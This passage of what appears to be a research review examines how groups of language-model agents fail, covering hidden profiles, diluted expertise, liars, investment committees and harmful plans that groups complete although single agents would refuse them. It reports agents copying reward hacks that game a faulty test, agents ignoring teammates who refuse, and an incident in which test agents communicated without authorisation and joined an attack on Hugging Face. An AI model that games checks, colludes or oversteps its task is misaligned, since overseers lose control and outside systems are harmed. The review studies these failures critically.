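In experiments with nine models, discussion generally helped less the further a group was above its threshold, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Models that reason before answering voiced their disagreement more often, but also privately adopted the majority's answer more readily. Switching their reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion.

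Reasoning models also tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the right one. Mansuri and colleagues measure how often a group shares enough facts to find the right answer, and separately how often it then answers correctly. A group that shares enough facts half the time, and answers correctly in 80% of those cases, is right about 40% of the time. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, shared enough facts more often than the reasoning models did. It used them less well but gained more from discussion overall.

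Hidden disagreement is only part of the problem. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion, but forcing them never to state it helped only one of four language models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Groups also recovered from wrong majorities more often than the model predicts. They did so when private facts, which the model leaves out, entered the discussion. In the hidden-profile experiment, agents could state only a choice and at most one private fact per round, so the experiment didn't test how well an agent could argue its case.

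### Compromise with an expert

A group can fail to benefit from an expert's advice even when every agent receives it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four different models discussed difficult questions for four rounds. The researchers compared each team with a ceiling, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly alone. In one condition, they also told the team which member had the most expertise on each question.

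| Test | Expert not named | Expert named | At least one member right | Loss with expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 25% |
| SimpleQA | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 7% |
| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 4% |

The paper's headline loss of 37.6%, or (46.5 − 29.0)/46.5, comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the team did not know who the expert was. Telling the team who the expert was reduced this loss to 25%. Across the five tests, doing so closed between a third and just over half of the gap, so finding the expert was a substantial part of the problem.

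The ceiling is also higher than any single member's score, because the best member changes from question to question and a weak model that guesses correctly counts as the expert on that question. In the paper, the best single model typically scores 5% to 15% below the ceiling, so these losses overstate how much an operator would gain by replacing the team with its best member.

The evidence is clearer in exercises where one agent really had expert knowledge. In one, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items differ from NASA's ranking. The expert's error was about 15 alone, but its team's was 25, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. In a similar exercise about survival at sea, the expert had an error of 20, and the team that knew who the expert was had an error of 31.

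The prompt that named the expert included instructions to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list. Another agent then proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon exercise and a third task based on Stasser and Titus's student election, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. The exercises also used two older, cheaper models. A randomly chosen member gave each team's final answer, so in teams with one expert, the answer usually came from a non-expert.

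If agents average two numbers, the result can't be further from the truth than the worse of the two. The teams in these exercises generally did at least as well as their average member, even though they did worse than the expert. But a compromise can be worse than both positions when a half-measure doesn't work. Suppose a factory costs $10m to build and will be worth $14m when finished. The expert recommends spending the full $10m, for a profit of $4m, and the others recommend spending nothing, which breaks even. They agree to spend $5m on half a factory that can't produce anything, and lose all of it.

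Averaging can also do more harm as a team grows. Suppose the expert is exactly right, the others all make the same error of 5 places, and every opinion has equal weight. The team's error is 2.5 places with two agents, 3.75 with four and 4.375 with eight. If the non-experts' errors were independent, many would cancel out in a larger team. Pappu and colleagues found that teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents, which is consistent with non-experts sharing their mistakes.

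### Scepticism and openness

Teams that dilute an expert's advice may also dilute a saboteur's. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking of the survival items and told it to harm the team's performance. The teams did only slightly worse than they did without a saboteur. If all eight agents have equal influence, a saboteur is as limited as an expert. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, and these teams had no expert, so the test can't show whether the same team would dilute the advice of both.

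A liar does far more harm when it has facts that the others need. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents each saw part of a story in which characters moved an object from place to place, and had to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority of the four agents whose answers were counted found the right location in 72.5% of runs. This fell to 14.2% when the fifth agent, which had seen the final move, lied about it. About half of the failed runs ended with a majority for the false location and half with no agreement.

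Another agent had also seen the final move and told the truth. By the last round, 71% of statements from the remaining three agents endorsed the liar's location, while 25% endorsed the honest witness's. Some lies described an extra move that the honest witness may have had no way to disprove, so the three agents were not necessarily careless.

The lie also worked when the key witness wasn't there to argue for it. In further tests with GPT-5.5, the witness left before the discussion. The other agents found the right location in 93 of 120 runs when the witness had provided no evidence, but in only 37 of 120 when it had provided a false statement.

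Anthropic's companion experiment tested whether an agent can learn which source to distrust. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so false ones eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

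An agent could do well in this experiment by distrusting anything that only one scout reports. In a hidden profile, that rule would discard the decisive facts, because only one agent holds each of them. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more sceptical in general would help in the first situation but hurt in the second.

A constructed example shows the conflict. Suppose the shared facts leave a 25% chance that option A is better, or odds of 1/3, and one agent reports a private fact in favour of A. If the agent is honest, it would make such a report 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when it isn't. A listener that trusts it multiplies the odds by 9 and reaches 75%. Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent would make the report half the time whatever the truth. The factor becomes

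(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70/0.30 = 2.33,

and the listener reaches only 44%. It stays with option B, which protects it from an unreliable agent but also makes it dismiss an honest one that has the decisive fact.

Yan and colleagues found that caution can prevent wrong agreement without helping a group find the truth. They added three observers that had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a majority for the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. They found the right location about as often as the participants did, in 32 runs compared with 31. When observers joined the discussion, the whole group reached 90% fewer majorities for the false location, but also fewer for the right one. This is a good trade-off if a wrong decision does much more harm than no decision.

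Spotting liars and using private facts conflict most for an agent that raises or lowers its trust in everyone at once. Mythos 5 led in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model can get better at both. Anthropic compares selective trust to the way courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents have no equivalent institutions yet, and often no reputation that others could check.

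## Harmful choices that single agents refuse

Most of the failures described so far are wrong answers. A group of agents can also agree to do something harmful, such as selling loans to households that will struggle to repay them. A single agent can refuse such a request, and developers train models to do so. A group might answer questions accurately and still agree to requests that its members would refuse on their own.

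To tell whether groups make harmful choices that their members would refuse alone, researchers also have to test the agents alone, as they do when studying wrong answers. But a model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, so most experiments show only how much more often groups do harm than single agents. They rarely show whether groups do harm that no member would do alone, or just do more of what some members would.

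### An AI consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of single agents and groups. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave both the same 12 tasks and ran them on the same model.

In ten of the tasks, the group is a consultancy that writes a business plan for a client. Each request is based on a case in which US authorities penalised a company. One client is a bank that wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. The bank mentions in its request that the most profitable borrowers are often lower-income and minority households that extend their loans and pay late fees. Managers, specialists and interns discuss the request by email, and a communications director writes the final proposal.

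In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers build software. One program recommends news articles, and false stories attract more views. The other selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating fewer patients saves money but misses more cases.

Seven language models scored each business plan from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measures how well a plan fits the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, so it tests whether a model follows its training rather than whether it is ethical in every sense. The software scores come directly from views, false stories, costs and missed cases. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, then calculated how far the groups' scores differed from those of single agents.

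| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy's plans were much better for business but scored lower on ethics, by almost half the scale. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings but was unchanged for news recommendations. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, GPT-4.1 because it already wrote unethical plans when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini because its agents often failed to format their emails correctly. The newest model in the study is Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

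The organisation's structure had little effect on the results. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, which were hierarchical, flat, arranged around a central agent or connected at random. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both the ethics and business scores. As expected, instructing more of the agents to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score and raised the business score.

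Because language-model judges might reward cautious wording, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them whether a single agent or a group had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents' plans an average of 0.72 and groups' plans 0.38, compared with the language models' averages of 0.85 and 0.42 for the same plans. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts, and only one person rated each plan, but their ratings make it unlikely that the automated scoring created the gap.

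Refusals account for about 22% of the gap, because the judges gave them nearly perfect ethics scores. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher overall on the original seven-point scale, but 2.27 points higher among plans that did what the client asked.

The same figures show roughly how often the single agent refused. Its refusals averaged 6.86 for ethics, and its full plans averaged 5.75. If the groups never refused, their average was 5.75 − 2.27 = 3.48, and the single agent's overall average was 3.48 + 2.92 = 6.40. For an average of 6.40, it must have refused, or proposed something quite different, in about 58% of its runs. If the groups sometimes refused too, that percentage is higher.

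Some of the harm seems to occur only in groups. In the bank and sepsis tasks, groups produced the least ethical results. But the researchers ran each consultancy task only 15 times, and an agent that writes no comparable plan in 15 runs might still write one up to 22% of the time, by the standard 95% interval. The single agent also received the whole request. The researchers did not test each specialist alone on its own part of the work, where it might have complied without hesitation.

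### How a refusal gets lost

From the transcripts, Shen and colleagues describe how a group ends up writing a plan that a single agent would refuse to write:

1. One agent drafts a response, and managers divide up the rest of the work. An intern searching the web or a specialist calculating costs sees a narrow task that looks harmless.
2. Specialists improve the draft. Each makes it more detailed and more profitable.
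3. Some agents object or refuse to take part. The others ignore their emails and then stop writing to them.
4. Agents that have doubts but want to be helpful add warnings to the plan without opposing it.
5. The communications director receives a nearly complete plan, mostly from agents that support it, and assembles the final version. It is less likely to refuse than an agent that someone asks directly.

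In the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One group proposed finding customers in postal areas where household incomes were below $45,000 and designing loans that encouraged them to refinance. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the group's plan reflected them only by proposing that the bank document its reasons in case regulators asked.

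A group that carries on without the members who refuse can be much more likely than a single agent to complete a harmful plan. Suppose that four agents each refuse a request 60% of the time, independently of each other. All four refuse only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so a group that stops only when everyone refuses completes the plan 87% of the time, compared with 40% for one agent. If a single refusal stopped the work, the group would complete the plan only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, so the real differences would be smaller. The group amplifies the harm here, since some members would have complied alone, and no agent has to persuade another.

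The explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on reading transcripts and did not remove one step at a time to see which ones matter. Some of the lower ethics scores may reflect poor coordination more than willingness to do harm. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked suspicious articles higher. False stories made up 88% of the group's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. As in the discursive dilemma, the members' contributions combined into a result that apparently none of them had chosen. In another run, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system approved another agent's script that maximised misinformation.

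### Moral judgments after discussion

Discussion can also change what agents consider acceptable. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), alone or in a six-round discussion with one or two copies of itself. The researchers call higher ratings more *utilitarian* because accepting the act means putting the total benefit above a rule against harming someone.

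All six models gave higher ratings in groups than alone. The study reports the increase as a change in log-odds, which is easier to understand as a factor that multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. The last column shows the effect each factor would have on a model that rates an act 5 or higher 20% of the time when alone.

| Model | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
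|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 (clear only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

Across all the models combined, the change was 0.31 for all dilemmas and 0.59 for personal ones, in which someone harms another person directly. The change was not significant for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person to save many. The newest of the six models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came out in April 2025, and no one appears to have published a test of this shift in newer models.

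In one published conversation, agents discussed a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. The first agent rated handing over a child at 2 and the second rated it at 3. The next four ratings were 4, 5, 5 and 5. The agents praised each other's reasoning and treated a higher rating from the other as a reason to raise their own.

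The experiment doesn't establish that other agents caused the shift. Solo agents answered once, while agents in groups read a long conversation before giving their final rating. Hao and colleagues found that a model may change its answer merely because someone asks again, so a fair comparison would also let solo agents reconsider for six rounds. The results also fit amplified harm better than harm that occurs only in groups, because they show that average ratings rose but not how many acts groups accepted that every solo agent had rejected.

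Whether a more utilitarian judgment is a worse one is also debatable. Someone who judges acts by their consequences would say that the groups were right to accept one death to prevent five, while someone who thinks people have rights that no benefit can override would say that the groups got worse. In the case of the two children, even many people who reject utilitarianism might find a rating of 5 more humane than a 2.

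Keshmirian and colleagues find the shift easier to defend when models treat everyone's interests more equally, a principle that legal systems share, than when they become more willing to break moral rules in general. They consider the second a risk, for example in a medical system bound by a doctor's duty not to harm patients. They write that models became more impartial after discussion, but in their table of individual results, five of the six models became less impartial and more willing to use harm as a means. The increase in willingness to harm is statistically clear for all five, and the drop in impartiality is clear for three. If the table is right, the shift is mostly of the kind that the researchers find harder to defend.

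Operators have reason to care about the shift whichever side is right. A hospital that tests a model alone and approves of its judgments has not approved the different judgments that three copies reach together.

### When discussion does not make groups more extreme

The utilitarian shift resembles *group polarisation*, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further the same way after discussing a question. But the utilitarian shift can reverse a group's initial leaning. If three agents rate an act 5, 6 and 6, polarisation would move them all towards 7, whereas simple compromise would leave them near 5.7. The agents that discussed the two children began at 2 and 3, on the "unacceptable" side of the scale. Polarisation would have pushed them towards 1, but they ended on the other side.

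Discussion does not always polarise a group. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, simulated groups of language-model agents with and without an extra sentence in each agent's profile giving a rule for how to behave. In their simulation of group polarisation, some of these rules made agents discuss more without making the group's opinions more extreme. Such results can depend on wording. In another of their simulations, different phrasings of one rule moved the outcome in opposite directions.

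Qian's committees, whose members nearly always kept their opening positions, are further evidence against a general drift to extremes.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can pick up forbidden behaviour from each other without debate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

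When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the teammate's influence, because on a problem that invites cheating, an agent is more likely both to see a teammate's cheat and to write its own. In other experiments, Vaid therefore planted a cheat in the record and controlled what else the agents saw.

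| What Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| The same sentence and one teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

The sentence alone accounts for about two-fifths of the rise from 7% to 96%, although the experiments used partly different problems. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still copied it when the record presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having an example that works and a sign that the system allows it, and less from conformity to other agents.

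Signs of disapproval only partly deterred agents from cheating. One line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A chat warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

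The cheating also spread between agents that saw only part of a group. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later, although no code in these networks was labelled "accepted". But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted more in a different experiment, where agents continued in the same conversation. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not.

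This is amplified harm, because some agents cheat without seeing another agent do it. Even if agents rarely cheat alone, a group is at risk when one cheater can lead others to cheat. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, a team of 4 has at least one cheater 25% of the time (1 − 0.93⁴), and a team of 16 has at least one 69% of the time. A developer who tested the model alone would measure only the 7% rate.

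The effect of one accepted cheat in the record varied greatly by model. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat, which puts its true cheating rate in that condition below about 4%. The ranking may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, and cheating on such a test does little harm in itself.

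### Agents that joined an attack

In a more serious case in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while others refused to take part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent had doubts about harming outside systems but went ahead after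 another agent posted its approval.

Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that, in OpenAI's view, training agents to work as subordinates of another agent played an important part in making them defer. In its own, more limited account, OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents worked together. It also describes agents adopting each other's goals, but does not attribute this to that training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, and they relied heavily on AI analysis that was sometimes wrong.

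It is also unclear how much difference the other agents made. Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' conduct may have given them an excuse more than a motive. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards for these tests. Much of the attack was deliberate collusion rather than a consensus failure, and many agents were misbehaving before they met, so amplified harm is the more likely description. The agent that overcame its doubts after receiving approval comes closer to group-only harm, but nobody has reported what it would have done without that approval.

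## Experiments with investment agents

The example of four agents buying a bad stake in a company was made up, but several research groups have built committees of agents that choose real investments, mostly in replays of past markets. The agents' portfolios became more alike in the two studies that tracked them from round to round. It is less clear why this happened or how much harm it does.

### Agent committees in investing

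In *AlphaAgents*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe a committee of three GPT-4o agents that they built at the asset manager BlackRock. One agent reads a company's financial filings, another reads news about it, and the third analyses its share price and trading volume. When their recommendations differ, they take turns debating until all three agree to buy or sell. The researchers tested the committee on 15 technology stocks over four months from February 2024, which is too short a period to separate skill from luck.

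Each agent sees only its own kind of data, so the other two learn of a warning in the filings only if the agent that reads the filings mentions it. The prompt also describes the agents as "tasked with coming to a consensus". In Qian's committees, agents expressed strong agreement much more often when they were instructed to seek common ground.

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), who co-founded a company called Altbridge, propose in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* to hand most of an institution's investment process to 44 agents. One agent classifies the state of the economy, others forecast returns for each type of asset, and 21 more each build a portfolio by a different method. One of the 21 is meant only to provide a contrasting view, so it looks for a reasonable portfolio that differs as much as possible from the average of the others. The 21 agents review each other's work and vote. An agent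 acting as chief investment officer then combines the surviving proposals and writes a memo that includes the dissenting views.

The 21 portfolios are less independent than they look because most of them draw on the same forecasts, which all start from one agent's reading of the economy. If that agent mistakes the start of a recession for an expansion, the error reaches most of the voters before they disagree. The dissenting agent uses the same forecasts, so it can challenge the portfolio but not the assumptions behind it. Ang and colleagues ran the system once, in March 2026, and stress that this run illustrates the design and doesn't test its performance.

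Some agents already trade with real money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts and most lost money. Each model traded alone rather than in a committee. Most of the evidence on committees comes from simulated markets and *backtests*, which replay past market data. The survey covers published research, so it can't show how many firms already let a committee of agents decide.

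### A small tilt that becomes a shared one

Okawa tested whether an initial leaning grows when agents debate a portfolio. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano received the same request to invest $10,000 in a diversified portfolio. Each agent proposed five assets and how much to invest in each. In later rounds, the agents saw each other's proposals and were prompted to revise their own based on the others' opinions. Each debate lasted seven rounds, and Okawa ran 50 debates at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.5.

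The main measure of bias was the share of money that agents put into US assets. An agent that invested $8,000 of its $10,000 in the US would score 80%. Another version used the share put into technology stocks. Performance was the portfolio's return from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, minus the return of a fund that tracks the global stock market.

At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial tilt towards the US became strong and shared within one or two rounds. At temperatures of 0.8 and 1.4, the initial tilt had much less effect. Groups at temperatures below about 0.5 reached a biased consensus early and earned lower returns than groups at higher temperatures. The same pattern appeared in the technology version and in an unrelated task, in which agents compared pairs of chatbot answers and favoured those written by their own model.

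The tilt grew between rounds, which suggests that the agents influenced each other, but Okawa had no control group of agents that revised their portfolios alone. In Okawa's two-option tasks, by contrast, GPT-4.1 models tended to move away from the majority. Okawa told agents in the portfolio prompt to use each other's opinions, which may explain the difference.

A high US share isn't always a mistake, because US companies make up more than half of the world stock market by value, so a neutral portfolio would also have a US share above 50%. The request for diversification makes a very heavy tilt toward US stocks hard to defend, but the loss was measured over a single 36-day period. If US stocks had done better in those weeks, the same portfolios might have looked like good choices. GPT-4.1 Nano is also a small model from April 2025, and stronger models may behave differently.

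Okawa then tried mixing temperatures within a group. Six agents, two each at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, built less concentrated portfolios and earned higher returns than groups with a single temperature. However, the paper implies that the single-temperature groups still had ten agents. If so, each agent in the mixed groups read five peers instead of nine, which would weaken social influence by almost half according to Okawa's formula. The benefit may therefore come partly from the smaller group.

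### Better arguments without better returns

The Stanford study *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether committees that reason better also invest better. Most agents ran on GPT-5 mini, and each specialised in an area such as the wider economy, company value, risk or price patterns. The agents received a memo about the economy and up to 35 stocks at the start of a quarter between late 2021 and 2025. They proposed portfolios, criticised each other's proposals and revised their own. A program then calculated how the final portfolio would have performed over the quarter, including its *Sharpe ratio*, the return above the risk-free rate divided by how much the portfolio's value fluctuated.

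GPT-5 scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and care with cause and effect. More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, partly because they told the agents to follow many of the rules that GPT-5 used for scoring. The score for evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.85, while the score for logic fell slightly. Scores declined in later rounds of debate.

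Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the total return, both too small to distinguish from zero. But the scores hardly varied (mean 0.84, standard deviation 0.02), which makes any relationship hard to detect. The comparison between prompts covers a wider range of scores. When a program averaged three agents' portfolios without debate, the Sharpe ratio was 0.99 with the simplest prompts and 1.04 with the most detailed ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

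The researchers also compared averaging with debate, using the same three roles and the same 35 market situations. After the debate, a judge agent wrote the final portfolio.

| | Average without debate | One round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Return over the quarter | 4.63% | 4.47% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Volatility (annual) | 21% | 20% |
| Largest fall in value | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Money left in cash | 7.5% | 12.6% |

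Huang, Alrassan and colleagues see lower risk as the main benefit of debate, but holding more cash can explain almost all of the reduction here. Debate reduced the invested share from 92.5% to 87.4%. Shrinking the original stock holdings by the same proportion, without a debate, would cut volatility from 21% to 19.8% and the largest fall from 9.3% to 8.8%.

In a longer debate with four agents and five rounds, the agents moved much further into cash. They initially wanted to keep between 10% and 50% of the money in cash, but by the last round they wanted 55% to 61%. Every agent ended up more cautious than the most cautious one had been at the start, which simple compromise can't explain. The researchers observe that low-risk positions are easy to defend in an argument, even when they don't offer the best expected return for the risk. A committee that keeps revising until nobody objects may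 drift towards cash for that reason.

This is the closest these studies come to a choice that no member would make alone. But the researchers tried the longer debate in only two market situations, and they didn't have agents revise five times without reading what their peers wrote.

Other signs of convergence are harder to interpret. In one situation from early 2022, two committees that assigned OpenAI and Google models to opposite roles produced identical portfolios, splitting the money equally among the stocks. The researchers attribute this to the agents deferring to each other, but an equal split is also an obvious default for an uncertain investor. It would often have been a good choice, since the debating committees beat it in only 33% of 455 runs.

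### When convergence does harm

To explain why disagreement is valuable, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues use a result about averages. When a group averages its members' forecasts,

group's squared error = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from the group's forecast.

Suppose a stock will return 5%, and two agents forecast 2% and 10%. The group's forecast is 6%, so its squared error is 1. The agents' own squared errors are 9 and 25, which average 17. Each agent is 4 points from the group's forecast, so the average squared distance is 16. Subtracting this from 17 gives the group's squared error of 1, as the formula says it should.

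Convergence makes a group less accurate only when it moves the average forecast away from the truth. If both agents compromise on 6%, the group's forecast and its error stay the same, because the individual errors shrink by exactly as much as the disagreement. But if the first agent gives way completely and both forecast 10%, the squared error rises from 1 to 25.

The Stanford committees sometimes followed this more harmful pattern. In two-agent committees, the agent that studied price patterns often adopted the position of the agent that studied the economy, so the group lost whatever the price analysis could have contributed.

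The researchers tried to prevent this by penalising agreement. If the agents' portfolios became too similar after revision, a program made them revise again, with instructions to change no more than 10% of their portfolio. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.64, an increase of 0.14 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.27). Milder requests to stay independent had no measurable effect. When a third agent, focused on risk, joined the committee, the gain shrank to 0.04 and could easily have been due to chance.

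Even the result with two agents is weak evidence. The researchers tested three main interventions, and if none of them worked, the chance that at least one would still show a change this clear is about 8%. (Another of the three improved the agents' causal reasoning, and the Sharpe ratio fell slightly.)

The models may also have memorized how some of the stocks performed. An agent that has memorized the winners does better if it keeps its first proposal, so limiting revisions could help in a test on past data but not in a future market. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% when the test period moved past the end of the model's training data.

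### Disagree or commit

Another approach is to let agents agree only if they give a reason. *FinCom* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee in which a research agent, a quantitative agent and a risk agent speak in turn, and a supervisor writes the final answer. Under the "disagree or commit" rule, each agent must either point out an error or gap in the previous agent's reasoning and supply evidence, or endorse the reasoning and add at least one new supporting fact.

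*FinCom*, Tan's project page about what seems to be an earlier version, reports average scores of 71.6% with the rule and 61.6% without it. That version ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was tested on 120 tasks written by its developers. The paper by Yang and colleagues uses the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90 tasks written by the developers and 50 questions from an outside benchmark.

| Tasks | Without the rule | With the rule |
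|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, all 120 tasks | 61.6% | 71.6% |
| Newer version, research | 46.4% | 54.2% |
| Newer version, quantitative finance | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Newer version, risk management | 59.3% | 90.5% |
| Newer version, outside benchmark | 66.0% | 58.7% |

The rule helped on the developers' own tasks but not on the outside benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule is better suited to long tasks that need several perspectives than to short questions.

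The large gain in risk management may be partly due to missing tasks. Each category has 30 tasks that a judge marks right or wrong, so the published score of 90.5% isn't possible if all 30 were counted (27 right answers would give 90.0%). The published figures fit 19 right out of 21 with the rule and 16 out of 27 without it, so some tasks seem to be missing from the averages. If every missing task was a failure, the scores would be 63% and 53%, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to 10.

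The scoring also doesn't measure whether agents agree too easily. A language model checked whether each answer contained everything in a reference answer and didn't contradict itself. Since the rule makes every agreeing agent add a fact, it could produce more complete answers without making any agent more independent. It could also strengthen a bad recommendation, because an agent that agrees with it has to find new support for it. To find out whether the rule makes agents more independent, the developers would need to count how often it stops them from abandoning right answers.

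### Traders that herd less than people

Economists at the US Federal Reserve found much less copying. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 trading experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. The asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing.

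This resembles the information cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues analyse, except that the price moves after every trade, so traders always do better by following their own signal than by copying others. After one purchase, the chance that the asset is worth 100 rises to 70%, so the price rises to 70. If the next trader has a favourable signal, it should value the asset at 84 and buy. An unfavourable signal would cancel out the first trader's, so it should value the asset at 50 and sell. The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The professionals followed the crowd regardless of their signal in about 5% of decisions, and the models never did.

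In another version, copying can be profitable because the price moves too slowly. There is only a 15% chance that news has changed the asset's value. If it has, traders with a signal know, but the market maker, which sets the price, doesn't and assumes that most trades are random.

In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example with four purchases and one sale. Each purchase multiplies an informed trader's odds that the asset is worth 100 by 2.26, but it multiplies the market maker's odds by only 1.17. The sale cancels one purchase, so the price is 62. An informed trader with an unfavourable signal should have odds of

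2.26³ × 3/7 = 4.9,

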